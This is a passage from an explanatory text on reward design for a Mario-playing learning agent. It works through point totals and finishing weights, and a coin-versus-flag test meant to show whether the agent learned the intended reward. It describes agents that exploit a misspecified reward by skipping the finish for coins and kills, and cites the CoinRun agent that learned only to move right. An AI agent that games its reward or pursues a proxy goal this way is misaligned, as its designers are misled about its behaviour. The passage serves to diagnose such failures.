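Changing D slightly shows why. Suppose Mario had left earlier and touched the flag as the clock ran out, with 60 coins and 30 kills. He would gain 1024 points for finishing but lose 1190 from having fewer coins and kills.

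Retraining could be misleading. If the designer raised the finishing weight by half, to 1536, D would still score highest, and the designer might conclude that the weight hardly matters. At 1700, C overtakes D, so the agent would start finishing and the problem would seem solved, but A would still score only 3064, well below D. In a level where Mario couldn't both defeat 20 enemies and reach the flag, C would be impossible and D would again score highest.

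A more direct test is a level where Mario can either collect a group of coins far from the route or finish, but not both. The designer can then vary the number of coins. If Mario would otherwise reach the flag just as time ran out, an agent that has learned the championship reward exactly should stay for the coins when there are more than 64. If the agent switches near that number, it has learned the reward, and any unintended trade-off comes from the weights. If it stays for ten coins, discounting is a likely cause. If it goes to the flag even when there are 100 coins, it may have learned only to move right, like the CoinRun agent, so its finishing rate isn't reliable evidence that the weights are right.

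A finishing weight above 5300 puts D below every finished run, as calculated earlier, but the designer should still repeat the gamble in which Mario turns back for 20 coins. With the championship's other weights and a finishing weight of 1024, turning back raises the average total if the chance of running out of time is below about 7.8%. At a finishing weight of 5300, that threshold falls to about 2.5%. A designer who would accept only a 0.1% risk needs a weight far above 5300.
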